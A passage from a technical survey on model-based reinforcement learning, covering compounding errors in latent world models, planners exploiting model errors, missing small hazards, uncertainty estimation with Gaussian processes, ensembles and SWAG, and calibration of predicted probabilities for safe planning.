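In image prediction, the useful rollout length depends on the model. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) compares three latent world models on simulated robot manipulation. One, built like LeWM, produced badly corrupted predictions by step 100 in all three examples. With the paper's own model, longer rollouts led to better policies over the range tested, perhaps because more of them reached a successful state. The survey *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists several remedies for compounding error and concludes that none eliminates it.

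### Picking the plan that the model overrates

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 equally good plans, and the model's score for each is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero. Each score is correct on average, but the planner picks the plan with the highest score, and that score overestimates the plan's true value by an average of 3.2 standard deviations of the error. The average overestimate is 1.5 standard deviations with 10 plans and 2.5 with 100, so comparing more plans increases the overestimate without improving the chosen plan.

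Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. *SAFER* (2026) applies it to a driving planner and adds that the selection favours plans that the data do not cover. Suppose, for example, that 990 of the plans are familiar, with scoring errors of standard deviation 1, and the other 10 are unfamiliar, with errors of standard deviation 5. The largest error among the unfamiliar plans averages 7.7, against 3.2 among the familiar ones. The planner will therefore usually choose an unfamiliar plan, though these make up only 1% of the candidates.

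The same thing can happen with a model that predicts collisions. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 plans collide and the model misses 2% of collisions, so on average two colliding plans look safe. If these plans cut across a hazard to reach the goal sooner, they score best among the plans that look safe, and the planner picks one of them. A random choice among the plans that look safe would collide only about once in 450 decisions. If the misses are independent, at least one colliding plan looks safe in 87% of decisions. Reducing this to 1% would require a miss rate of 0.01%.

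A model tends to make similar errors on similar plans, so real misses are not independent. They would affect fewer decisions than independent misses, but in those decisions whole groups of colliding plans would look safe. The cross-entropy method could make this worse, since it samples each new round of candidate plans near the best plans from the previous round. If plans with missed collisions score well, later rounds will contain more plans like them.

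*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish et al., 2026) formalises model exploitation as an overestimate of the return. It cites a bound that depends on the worst model error in the region where the agent uses the model. An actor trained in imagination, such as Dreamer's, can also exploit model errors.

*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in DINO-WM and JEPA-WM planners, which score plans by their predicted distance from a goal image. Jia and colleagues carried out the plans in Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and applied the same score to the images that resulted. The score ranked a successful plan above a failed one 94% of the time on real outcomes, but 54% of the time, close to guessing, on DINO-WM's predictions.

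In one task, the model predicted that the chosen plan would open a door, but the door stayed half open. In all 68 tasks where the candidate plan that DINO-WM rated best failed, the real outcome was further from the goal than the model had predicted, by a median factor of 2.3. Making the search four times larger improved the predicted outcome in 108 of 112 tasks, but the number of tasks solved with DINO-WM fell from 45 to 43. With JEPA-WM it rose from 27 to 34, a gain that could be due to chance.

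Some failures occur because the search misses a good plan, not because it exploits the model's errors. On PushT, where a planner pushes a T-shaped block into position, DINO-WM rated a known solution above every candidate in 29 of 34 failures. When Jia and colleagues degraded the model by storing its weights at lower precision, most failures on the same task were scoring errors instead.

A more aggressive search method does not necessarily exploit the model more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares planners on PointGoal1, a goal-reaching task with hazards. All of them overpredicted the return by about 2, and a hybrid planner that follows gradients through the model did not overpredict more than planners that sample plans. Janner and colleagues found that their model tended to underestimate returns on short rollouts.

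### Hazards that the latent state leaves out

A planner can't avoid a hazard that is missing from the latent state, however well it searches. A hazard of 3×3 pixels covers 9 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64×64 image, or about 0.2%. If the model reconstructs the hazard as floor, and the two colours differ by 0.5 in each channel on a scale from 0 to 1, the squared error is the same as if every pixel were off by 0.023, a difference few people would notice. A reconstruction loss can therefore penalise a missing hazard no more than a slight change in brightness across the whole image.

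*Dreaming* (2020) calls the loss of small objects "object vanishing" and reports it in Dreamer. Its version without image reconstruction did better on manipulation tasks with small objects and on tasks with thin poles, but showed no significant difference where the key objects were large. *MuDreamer* (2024) describes the same problem with the ball in the cup-catching task. *TaskSense* (2026) still reports substantial drops in performance when the relevant objects occupy a small part of a cluttered image.

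A model trained without reconstruction can still lose important details. On the cheetah task, the model in *Dreaming* lost the floor's chequered pattern, which the agent needs to judge its speed. None of these experiments measures collisions with a tiny hazard, so the 3×3 example is an extrapolation from models that failed to preserve balls and poles.

A hazard can also enter the latent state but fade during a rollout, when no new images arrive. In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) trained an RSSM on 64×64 images from a driving simulator and readings such as speed and steering. They added a small network that detects obstacles from the latent state. With states inferred from the simulator's images, the detector ranked a scene with an obstacle above a clear one 85% of the time. This fell to 79% after one imagined step and to 71% after 15.

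The agent avoided none of nine obstacles when it relied on its latent states, but avoided all nine when Kwon and colleagues gave it the obstacles' coordinates and hand-built avoidance rules. They removed the coordinates and rules together, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered. They also trained only one model. The detector was trained only on states inferred from real images, so part of its decline may come from the unfamiliar form of the imagined states. The detector's largest single drop came at the first imagined step.

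Objects can disappear and reappear in longer rollouts. In one model version's 64-step prediction in *Frozen Flows Forget* (2026), an object that a robot was carrying disappeared between steps 28 and 40, then reappeared in the basket. A planner that scored only the final image would not detect the disappearance or anything the object had hit on the way.

When an object is occluded, the model's latent state has to retain what the camera no longer shows. If a box hides a hazard, for example, the latent state has to keep the hazard's position until the car has passed. Wang and colleagues warn that if the hazard moves in the meantime, a planner may rank its plans using the old position.

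Some dangerous quantities never appear in the image. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a safety controller was meant to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. With a model trained on colour images, the controller failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials. With a model that also used an infrared camera, it succeeded every time. In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. For over half of the action sequences that spilled rice, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill.

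High overall accuracy can hide this sort of failure. A simple classifier that used features of the colour images labelled 87% of the wax data correctly. When Kim and colleagues gave safe and unsafe cases equal weight, its accuracy was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Better predictions without better plans

Improving a world model's predictions does not always improve the plans made with it. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) altered only the last layer of a cartpole model, about 1% of its parameters, to make the planner do worse. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood the model assigned to held-out data rose slightly. This was a deliberate attack on a model of measured states, so it shows that an accurate model can lead to bad plans, not that this happens often. But when they compared 1,000 cartpole models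 on data from across the whole state space, they also found no clear relation between likelihood and reward.

Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, looked for the same mismatch in models that work from images. They continued training these models in 18 combinations of model, task and training recipe, then compared the models' choices among fixed sets of plans with known real outcomes. Prediction error fell in all 18 cases, but the choice of plan clearly improved in only 7. On a task with a cube, the error fell by 23%, but the chosen plans were no better than before.

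One explanation for why more accurate predictions do not always lead to better plans is that much of the error is common to all the plans. If a model overestimates every plan's distance from the goal by 10 centimetres, the ranking stays the same, so training that removes the error improves the predictions but not the choice of plan. Shared error does matter for a cost budget, which compares each plan with a fixed number. If every plan has a true cost of 30 and the model predicts 20, all of the plans wrongly appear to meet a budget of 25. An agent with a safety limit therefore has to predict the cost itself accurately, as well as rank the plans correctly.

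*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the proposed remedies. One early proposal, from the 2020 cartpole study, gives more weight to training data near the best known trajectory. It improved performance when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good trajectory in advance. It might also make plans less safe, because states close to an accident usually lie away from the best trajectory and would get even less weight in training.

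### What replanning repairs

An agent that replans after every observation starts each rollout from a fresh image, so its prediction errors do not accumulate over the whole episode. If a car turns more widely than the model predicted, the next plan starts from where the car actually is. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) compared replanning with carrying out a single plan, using JEPA-WM. Replanning raised success from 77.1% to 91.0% in a maze, but only from 67.4% to 68.1% on Push-T. These figures measure how often the agent reached its goal and do not account for harm it did on the way.

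Replanning cannot supply information that the latent state lacks. In the wax experiment, the controller received a new image at every step but still let the wax overheat in most trials, because the images did not show the temperature. Replanning also does not solve the selection problem. Each new plan is the one that scored highest in another search, so an episode of 1,000 steps can give the planner up to 1,000 opportunities to choose a plan whose value the model overestimates. Many of these mistakes will be harmless because the agent carries out only the first action before it receives a new observation, but near a hazard a single action may cause harm.

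Some model errors become apparent only when no action can prevent the harm. Suppose a car travelling at 2 metres per second can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs half a metre to stop. If its model detects a wall only when it is 30 centimetres away, and there is no room to steer around it, the car will hit the wall at about 1.3 metres per second, however good the new plan is. Seo and colleagues describe such a state as one from which the robot is "doomed to fail" despite its best efforts. With the wax, the robot can reach a similar state, because the wax keeps melting for a while after the robot lifts the pan.

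To stay out of these states, the agent has to predict the danger while it can still act. PlaNet's plans cover 12 actions. If the car will hit the wall in 15 actions unless it starts braking now, none of those plans includes the collision. A longer plan would include it, but the prediction could drift further over the extra steps.

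## Estimating what the model does not know

PlaNet's single set of weights does not show which predictions rest on too little data. A posterior over models would, but researchers cannot compute one exactly for large neural networks. They have either used a simpler kind of model, for which they can, or approximated the posterior with a few networks.

### Gaussian processes and PILCO

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It has no fixed list of weights and predicts directly from the stored data. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, describe PILCO (Probabilistic Inference for Learning Control), which uses one Gaussian process for each dimension of the state. Each process takes the current state and action together as its input $x$ and predicts how much that dimension will change. It assumes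 that nearby inputs lead to similar changes, with covariance

$$k(x, x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{(x_i - x_i')^2}{\ell_i^2}\Big).$$

The length scales $\ell_i$ determine what counts as nearby, and PILCO fits them to the data. After $n$ observed changes $y$, the prediction for a new input $x_*$ has mean $m$ and variance $v$:

$$m = k_*^\top (K + \sigma_w^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad v = \sigma_f^2 - k_*^\top (K + \sigma_w^2 I)^{-1} k_*.$$

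Here $K$ contains the covariances among the stored inputs, $k_*$ those between the stored inputs and $x_*$, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the noise variance. The model's uncertainty rises with distance from the data. With one noiseless observation, $v$ is 1% of its original value a tenth of a length scale away, 63% at one length scale and 98% at two.

To predict several steps ahead, PILCO passes a Gaussian distribution of states through the model. The result is no longer Gaussian, so PILCO replaces it with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance, which is called moment matching. It then adjusts the policy to lower the expected cost over the predicted sequence.

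On a simulated task of swinging up a pole on a cart, PILCO succeeded 94.52% of the time. When Deisenroth and colleagues kept the mean of its Gaussian process but discarded the variance, the success rate fell to zero. Random early actions seldom bring the pole near the top, so the model has to extrapolate there. Without the variance, its long-term predictions were essentially arbitrary. On a physical cart and pole, PILCO learned the task from 17.5 seconds of data.

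PILCO also learned to move a robot arm around obstacles without ever hitting them, even during training. The cost function penalised collisions. A wide predicted distribution of the arm's position can overlap an obstacle even when its mean is clear of it, so passing close has a high expected cost until the model improves.

Each predicted step takes computation proportional to $n^2E^2D$, where $n$ is the number of data points, $E$ the number of predicted dimensions and $D$ the number of inputs. For the cart and pole, $E = 4$ and $D = 5$. PlaNet's latent state has 230 numbers and the car has two action values, so the same calculation would take about 150,000 times as long for equal $n$. PILCO already needed an approximation that took less computation beyond 300 data points. It did once learn to stack blocks with the arm using a camera, but a separate tracking program reduced each image to the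 block's three coordinates.

PILCO can also underestimate how quickly uncertainty grows. Suppose the plausible models differ in how far they predict the car drifts at each step, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. A model's error repeats at every step, so after 25 steps the standard deviation should be 25 cm. PILCO treats the errors as independent between steps, so they partly cancel and it gets 5 cm. Deisenroth and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but add that moment matching typically errs in the cautious direction.

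### Approximating the posterior for neural networks

The simplest substitute for the posterior is a bootstrapped ensemble, a set of $B$ equally weighted networks. Each network starts from different random weights and trains on $N$ transitions drawn with replacement from the $N$ recorded ones, so it misses about 37% of them. The networks learn the same thing where data are plentiful and extrapolate differently elsewhere.

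Training an ensemble of $B$ models and predicting with it both take $B$ times the computation of a single model. Five members cover very little of a space with millions of weights, and nothing in the training loss makes them differ on unfamiliar inputs. If they all extrapolate alike, their disagreement will be low on those inputs even where their error is high.

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. Leaving it on afterwards and repeating the prediction several times gives an estimate of uncertainty from only one trained network. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) credits Gal and Ghahramani with showing that this is approximate Bayesian inference.

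However, the uncertainty estimate depends on the dropout rate. Suppose a model has a single weight and outputs $wx/(1-p)$ with probability $1-p$ and zero otherwise. Its mean is $wx$ and its standard deviation is $|wx|\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. At $p = 0.1$, the standard deviation is a third of the mean's magnitude, regardless of how many examples the model was trained on. A large network can average some of this noise away, but a fixed rate still does not reflect the amount of data. A later version, concrete dropout, learns the rate.

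Maddox and colleagues propose SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian), which fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through. One takes a trained network and continues gradient descent at a high, constant learning rate, so that the weights keep moving around the solution. SWAG records their mean $\bar\theta$, the variance of each weight in a diagonal matrix $\Sigma$, and the last $K$ deviations from the running mean as the columns of a matrix $\hat D$. It can then draw a new network:

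$$\tilde\theta = \bar\theta + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,\Sigma^{1/2} z_1 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,\hat D z_2,$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ contain independent standard normal numbers. The middle term varies each weight separately, while the last moves many weights together in directions that training actually took.

SWAG adds almost nothing to the computing cost of training but has to store $K + 2$ extra copies of the weights. Each sampled network then costs as much to run as an ensemble member. As and colleagues used it for the car's world model. (Evidential networks, which output an uncertainty estimate in a single pass, avoid even the repeated predictions.)

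Maddox and colleagues found that the posterior is roughly Gaussian within one basin of attraction, the region from which gradient descent leads to the same solution. But SWAG won't sample weights from another basin, even if they fit the data equally well and predict something else for the fast turn. An ensemble trained from several starting points might find them. The theory that motivated SWAG also rests on assumptions that, as its own paper reports, do not hold for deep networks, so the evidence for it is mainly experimental and comes largely from image classification.

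### Splitting the variance

All of these methods give several predictions for the same action, and one can divide their combined variance into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. Let model $b$ predict an outcome with mean $\mu_b$ and variance $\sigma_b^2$. Its expected squared outcome is $\sigma_b^2 + \mu_b^2$. The variance of the mixture is the average of these minus the square of the overall mean $\bar\mu$:

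$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_b (\sigma_b^2 + \mu_b^2) - \bar\mu^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_b \sigma_b^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_b (\mu_b - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Suppose five models predict how much room the car will have as it passes a hazard. Their means are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.5 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The aleatoric variance is $0.1^2 = 0.010$. The overall mean is 0.9, and the squared differences from it are 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.16. Their average, 0.044, is the epistemic variance. It makes up about four fifths of the total variance, and more data could reduce it. With more data, the models' predictions should converge, as *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* (2023) describes.

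Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the fifth model. Without it, the epistemic variance would be 0.005. The disagreement matters if the car needs at least half a metre of clearance. Under the mixture of the five predictions, the chance of passing closer than that is 10%, because the fifth model predicts a 50% chance and the others almost none. Under a single Gaussian with the same mean and total variance, as used in moment matching, the chance is about 4%.

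### Comparing whole distributions

The variance split measures epistemic uncertainty only by how much the models' means differ. Suppose one model predicts that the car will pass at 1 metre, and another that it will pass at either 0.5 or 1.5 metres with equal probability. Both means are 1 metre, so the epistemic variance is zero, even though the models disagree about whether the car could pass as close as 0.5 metres.

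*Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2018) measures disagreement between models as the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. This difference, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, equals the information the agent can expect to gain about which model is right by observing the outcome, so it can also serve as a reward for exploration. If every model predicts the same broad spread, both entropies are equally high and the difference is zero.

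The entropy of a mixture of Gaussians has no exact formula. Shyam and colleagues therefore use the quadratic Rényi entropy, $H_2(p) = -\ln \int p(y)^2\,dy$, which has one. If model $i$ predicts mean $\mu_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$, the resulting Jensen–Rényi divergence is

$$\mathrm{JRD} = -\ln\Big[\frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}\Big] + \frac{1}{B}\sum_i \ln G_{ii}, \qquad G_{ij} = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12 (\mu_i-\mu_j)^\top(\Sigma_i+\Sigma_j)^{-1}(\mu_i-\mu_j)\big)}{|\Sigma_i+\Sigma_j|^{1/2}}.$$

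$G_{ij}$ measures how much predictions $i$ and $j$ overlap. For the five clearances, the divergence is 0.58. It would be zero if the models agreed, and would reach its maximum of $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ if no two of the equally wide predictions overlapped.

The divergence and the epistemic variance can respond differently to the same change. If each model's standard deviation were 0.5 metres instead of 0.1, the epistemic variance would stay at 0.044, but the divergence would fall to 0.08 because the predictions would overlap almost completely. If the fifth model predicted 5 metres instead of 0.5, the epistemic variance would rise to 2.56, but the divergence would barely change because that prediction already hardly overlapped the others. A designer who cares about the size of a possible error in metres therefore has reason to use the variance as well as the divergence.

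The quadratic version can also be negative when the predicted spreads are very unequal, a flaw the Jensen–Shannon divergence does not have. For example, it is −0.95 for two models that predict the same mean but have standard deviations of 0.1 and 10. In their continuous tasks, Shyam and colleagues pull all the variances most of the way towards a common upper limit, which makes negative values less likely.

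The formula works with any method that produces several Gaussian predictions. For example, *Active Exploration in Bayesian Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2024) pairs it with dropout.

### Ensembles that plan: PETS

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, brought uncertainty estimates to larger tasks than Gaussian processes could handle. Their algorithm is called PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling). It trains five bootstrapped networks, each of which predicts a mean and a variance for the next state by minimising

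$$\sum_n (\mu_\theta - s_{n+1})^\top \Sigma_\theta^{-1} (\mu_\theta - s_{n+1}) + \ln\det\Sigma_\theta.$$

The first term penalises errors that are large relative to the predicted variance, and the second stops the network from predicting a huge variance everywhere. Neither term controls the variance away from the training data. Chua and colleagues saw it occasionally collapse to zero or explode there, so they keep it between the lowest and highest values found on the training data.

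PETS chooses actions with the cross-entropy method, as PlaNet does. To score a sequence of actions, it starts 20 simulated copies of the current state, called particles, and assigns each to one of the five networks. Each particle moves by sampling from its network's prediction. In the TS∞ variant, a particle keeps the same network throughout. In TS1, it draws a new network at every step, which lets errors cancel as they do in PILCO. With TS∞, the variance many steps ahead can be split into the spread among particles of the same network, which is aleatoric, and the spread between the networks' averages, which is epistemic.

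Chua and colleagues tested PETS on four simulated tasks whose states are described by 4 to 17 numbers. In fewer than 100 trials, it matched the final performance of PPO, a standard model-free method, on all four. On the half-cheetah task, it needed 125 times fewer samples than PPO and 8 times fewer than SAC, a more efficient model-free method. An earlier model-based method with a deterministic network had much lower final performance than PETS. A Gaussian process did slightly better than PETS on the cart-pole task but was too slow to run on the others.

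They also replaced parts of the algorithm to see which mattered. The probabilistic ensemble did best on every task except cart-pole. Overall, a single probabilistic network came second, an ensemble of deterministic networks third, and a single deterministic network last. How the particles moved between networks made only a small difference. The single probabilistic network keeps no posterior over models, so predicting a spread seems to account for a good part of the improvement, and epistemic uncertainty for only some of it.

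PETS scores a plan by its average reward over the particles. If one network in five predicts a crash, the plan's score drops by about a fifth of the crash penalty, and PETS may still choose it. The experiments measured reward and set no limit on safety violations.

### Five models for PlaNet

*PlaNet of the Bayesians* (Okada, Kosaka and Taniguchi, 2020) applied the same idea to camera images. Its agent, PlaNet-Bayes, has five versions of the RSSM's memory and of two fully connected layers. Each version keeps its own latent state and predicts its own rollouts, and a plan's score is its average reward over the five. To keep computation the same, Okada and colleagues cut the number of candidate plans per planning round from 1,000 to 200, which still gives $200 \times 5 = 1{,}000$ rollouts.

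PlaNet-Bayes also changes the search. PlaNet averages its best plans, even when they pass a hazard on different sides, while PlaNet-Bayes fits a mixture of five Gaussians, which can keep both routes. The table gives mean episode rewards with standard deviations over four training runs, using the last ten trials of each.

| Version | Ball in cup | Finger | Cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaNet | 719 ± 325 | 289 ± 284 | 1,282 ± 295 | 845 ± 131 |
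| Five models only | 797 ± 219 | 557 ± 296 | 1,577 ± 329 | 1,031 ± 167 |
| Mixture of plans only | 515 ± 431 | 304 ± 260 | 1,101 ± 280 | 896 ± 99 |
| Both (PlaNet-Bayes) | 842 ± 187 | 818 ± 54 | 1,738 ± 300 | 1,099 ± 153 |

Using five models with the original search raised the mean reward on every task, with gains ranging from 11% on the ball-in-cup task to 93% on the finger task. Adding the mixture of plans to the five models increased the gain further, but the mixture did not help consistently with a single model. Okada and colleagues suggest that the single model's good plans were too similar for the mixture to be useful.

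These scores aren't comparable with PlaNet's original ones. The new experiments allowed stronger actions on three tasks, removed the upper limit on reward in the cheetah and walker tasks, and changed the walker's task to running. With four runs and standard deviations this large, the smaller differences could be due to chance, particularly on the ball-in-cup task.

Okada and colleagues report that an earlier Bayesian version of PlaNet by Tran and colleagues, which placed a distribution over the weights of a single network, did not improve the final score on the cheetah task. Ensembles can help an agent earn more reward when it learns from images, but none of these results shows whether the five models disagree about a hazard the agent has not seen before.

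### When the encoder hides the difference

The five models in PlaNet-Bayes share the convolutional encoder that turns pixels into features. Okada and colleagues list the layers they duplicated, and the encoder is not among them. Most ensembles for images also share an encoder.

Let $e$ be the shared encoder, $o$ an image of clear floor, and $o'$ the same scene with a new kind of hazard. If $e(o') = e(o)$, then every member $f_b$ receives the same input in both cases:

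$$f_b(e(o'), a) = f_b(e(o), a) \quad \text{for every } b.$$

The ensemble members then disagree about the hazard exactly as much as they do about clear floor, which is very little if the car has often crossed clear floor. Increasing the ensemble from five members to a hundred would not help.

In image classifiers, this failure is called feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) studies a Gaussian process that takes a neural network's features as input. An unconstrained network can map familiar and unfamiliar images to the same features, so the Gaussian process, which would normally be uncertain away from its data, makes confident predictions for both. The paper shows that the training objective encourages this collapse.

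One might expect an RSSM to be safer, because it has to reconstruct the image. But *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that features irrelevant to a classification task could collapse completely even with a reconstruction loss. What reduced the collapse was a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which keeps distances between features in proportion to distances between inputs:

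$$c_1\|o - o'\| \le \|e(o) - e(o')\| \le c_2\|o - o'\|.$$

Such constraints can work well for images that differ as a whole. Using one, *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) found no overlap between the feature densities of familiar and unfamiliar images. A small hazard is harder to detect because the constraint only guarantees a separation proportional to the difference in pixels, which is tiny when the hazard covers only a few of them. Preserving every detail can also harm classification. When the architecture had to encode colour that was irrelevant to the task, it classified images with unfamiliar colours less accurately.

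Complete collapse is the extreme case, and in practice an encoder may preserve some signs of novelty. Seo and colleagues changed the appearance of a tower of blocks in front of a robot arm. When they recoloured one block, the ensemble's uncertainty stayed below the alarm threshold, and the model's predictions remained reliable. After much larger changes to the scene, the uncertainty rose above the threshold and the robot stopped. These few illustrative cases do not provide a rate of missed detections, and none involved a small hazard in an otherwise familiar picture.

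The ensemble can go in several places. Seo and colleagues train one world model, freeze it, and then train five or ten small networks to predict its next latent state. Computing the latent state and its uncertainty together takes less than a tenth of a second. They argue that duplicating the RSSM's own transition network works less well because the copies learn while the latent states they must predict are still changing. They concede that disagreement within a separate ensemble may not match the true uncertainty of the world model that makes the predictions.

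They compared the two designs on a simulated car that had never experienced a failure. The separate ensemble, with disagreement measured by the Jensen–Rényi divergence, led to policies that stayed safe in 96.7% of test runs. An ensemble of RSSM transition networks reached 92.5% using a simpler measure, the variance of the predicted means. The separate ensemble reached 93.8% with that kind of measure, so most of the gap may come from how disagreement was measured. Both designs take their latent states from a single encoder, so the comparison provides no evidence about the collapse problem.

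An ensemble of whole models, each with its own encoder, could in principle detect a hazard that some encoders drop and others keep. It would take more compute, since training five independent copies of PlaNet would need 50 to 100 GPU-hours. The models' latent states would also not be directly comparable, because the seventh number in one model need not mean the same as the seventh in another. One would have to compare predictions in common units, such as the reward or the expected cost of a plan.

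Separate encoders may still make the same errors. If the training loss gives a few pixels almost no weight, the five encoders may all ignore them, and bootstrapping won't help when no image in the data contains the hazard. Likewise, every copy of a cost predictor trained only on harmless episodes could predict zero cost.

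## Calibrating the model's probabilities

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. An ensemble can correctly rate a sharp turn as riskier than a gentle one and still be miscalibrated. If it predicts a 10% chance of collision for turns that end in one 30% of the time, a planner that accepts risks of up to 10% will take turns three times as dangerous as its designer allowed. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) argued in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* that planning depends heavily on calibration, and proposed a simple way to correct a miscalibrated model.

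### What calibration requires

For discrete states, let $\hat T(s' \mid s, a)$ be the probability that the model gives to the next state $s'$. The model is calibrated if, for every $s'$ and every $p$,

$$P\big(S' = s' \,\big|\, \hat T(s' \mid S, A) = p\big) = p.$$

Of all the times that the model gave $s'$ a probability of 80%, $s'$ followed in 80%.

For a continuous quantity, such as the car's clearance from a hazard, the model predicts a cumulative distribution function $F_t$, where $F_t(y)$ is the predicted probability that the outcome is at most $y$. It is calibrated if the actual outcomes $y_t$ satisfy

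$$P\big(F_t(y_t) \le p\big) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

so that 5% of outcomes fall below the model's 5th percentile, half fall below its median, and so on. This condition concerns only the average over all situations. Suppose that half the data come from open floor, where outcomes never fall below the 5th percentile, and half from beside hazards, where they do so 10% of the time. The average is 5%, so the model meets the condition at that level even though it is overconfident exactly where the car could do harm.

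A reliability curve shows how far a model is from calibration. For several levels $p_j$, it plots the fraction $\hat p_j$ of outcomes that fell below the model's $p_j$ quantile against $p_j$. A calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal. Malik and colleagues summarise the departure from the diagonal as $\sum_j (\hat p_j - p_j)^2$, and recommend measuring it on data not used to train or correct the model.

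Calibration alone does not make a model useful. Suppose the car makes gentle and sharp turns equally often and touches a hazard in 2% of the gentle ones and 18% of the sharp ones. A model that predicts 10% for every turn is calibrated, since the car touches a hazard in 10% of all turns, but the planner can't use it to choose between turns. A model that predicts 2% for gentle turns and 18% for sharp ones is also calibrated, and it is sharper, meaning that its predictions lie further from the average rate of 10%.

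A proper scoring rule measures calibration and sharpness together. It is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true distribution. One example is the Brier score, the average of $(q - y)^2$, where $q$ is the predicted probability of an event and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Among cases with the same forecast $q$, if the event happens with frequency $p$, the expected score is

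$$\underbrace{(q-p)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{sharpness}}.$$

The model that always predicts 10% scores 0.0900, and the one that predicts 2% and 18% scores 0.0836. A third model that predicts 1% and 9%, half the true risk each time, scores 0.0877. It is miscalibrated, yet it scores better than the constant model and ranks the turns correctly. Malik and colleagues argue that calibration matters much more than sharpness in reinforcement learning, but they concede that an uncalibrated model may still work well if it ranks actions correctly. Under a 10% risk limit, however, the third model would let the planner take sharp turns, because it predicts a 9% risk when the true risk is 18%.

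### Fitting a correction

The procedure of Malik and colleagues adds one step to ordinary model-based learning:

1. Run the agent with the current model and add the new transitions to the data.
2. Split all the data into a training set and a calibration set.
3. Train the model on the training set.
4. For each transition in the calibration set, compute $F_t(y_t)$, the level of the predicted distribution at which the outcome fell. Then fit an increasing curve $R$ that maps each level $p$ to the fraction of outcomes at or below it.
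5. Replace each prediction $F_t(y)$ by $R(F_t(y))$, plan with the corrected model, and start again.

The data for step 4 have to be separate, because a network usually fits its training outcomes more closely than new ones and would look better calibrated than it is. If $R$ is exact, the corrected model meets the definition, since

$$P\big(R(F_t(y_t)) \le p\big) = P\big(F_t(y_t) \le R^{-1}(p)\big) = R\big(R^{-1}(p)\big) = p.$$

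Suppose the model predicts a clearance of 1.0 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, which puts its 5th percentile at 0.84 metres. On the calibration set, outcomes fall below the predicted 5th percentile 15% of the time, so $R(0.05) = 0.15$, and below the predicted 1st percentile 5% of the time, so $R(0.01) = 0.05$. The corrected 5th percentile is therefore the model's original 1st percentile, 0.77 metres. A planner that requires at least 0.8 metres of clearance with 95% probability would accept this plan before the correction but reject it afterwards.

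The correction requires no change to the network, but it needs enough data in the tails. With 500 independent transitions in the calibration set, about 25 outcomes would fall below the old 1st percentile, and the estimate of 5% would have a standard error of one percentage point. Successive steps of one episode resemble each other, so 500 of them would give a less precise estimate. A calibration set of this size would be far too small to estimate the probability of a harm that should happen once in 10,000 steps.

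### What the guarantee covers

Malik and colleagues prove that a calibrated model gets averages right. Their Lemma 1 concerns a model $Q(Y \mid X)$ of discrete variables that is calibrated for data from a distribution $P$. For any function $G$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(Y)}\big[G(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(X)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q(Y \mid X = x)}\big[G(y)\big].$$

The proof groups the cases by the probability that the model gave to each outcome. If the model is calibrated, the observed frequency in each group equals that probability, so adding up the groups gives the model's average prediction. When $G$ is the cost, the average predicted cost therefore equals the average real cost.

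Theorem 1 extends the lemma to whole policies. In a discrete Markov decision process, a policy has the same value under the true dynamics as under any calibrated model. This doesn't justify planning with any such model, because the proof defines calibration over the states and actions that the same policy visits in the long run, and defines the policy's value as an average over those states. The value is therefore the policy's average reward per step divided by $1 - \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. One could calculate it without a model by running the policy and averaging the rewards. Even a model that ignores the current state and action, and always predicts each next state with its long-run frequency, would satisfy the theorem.

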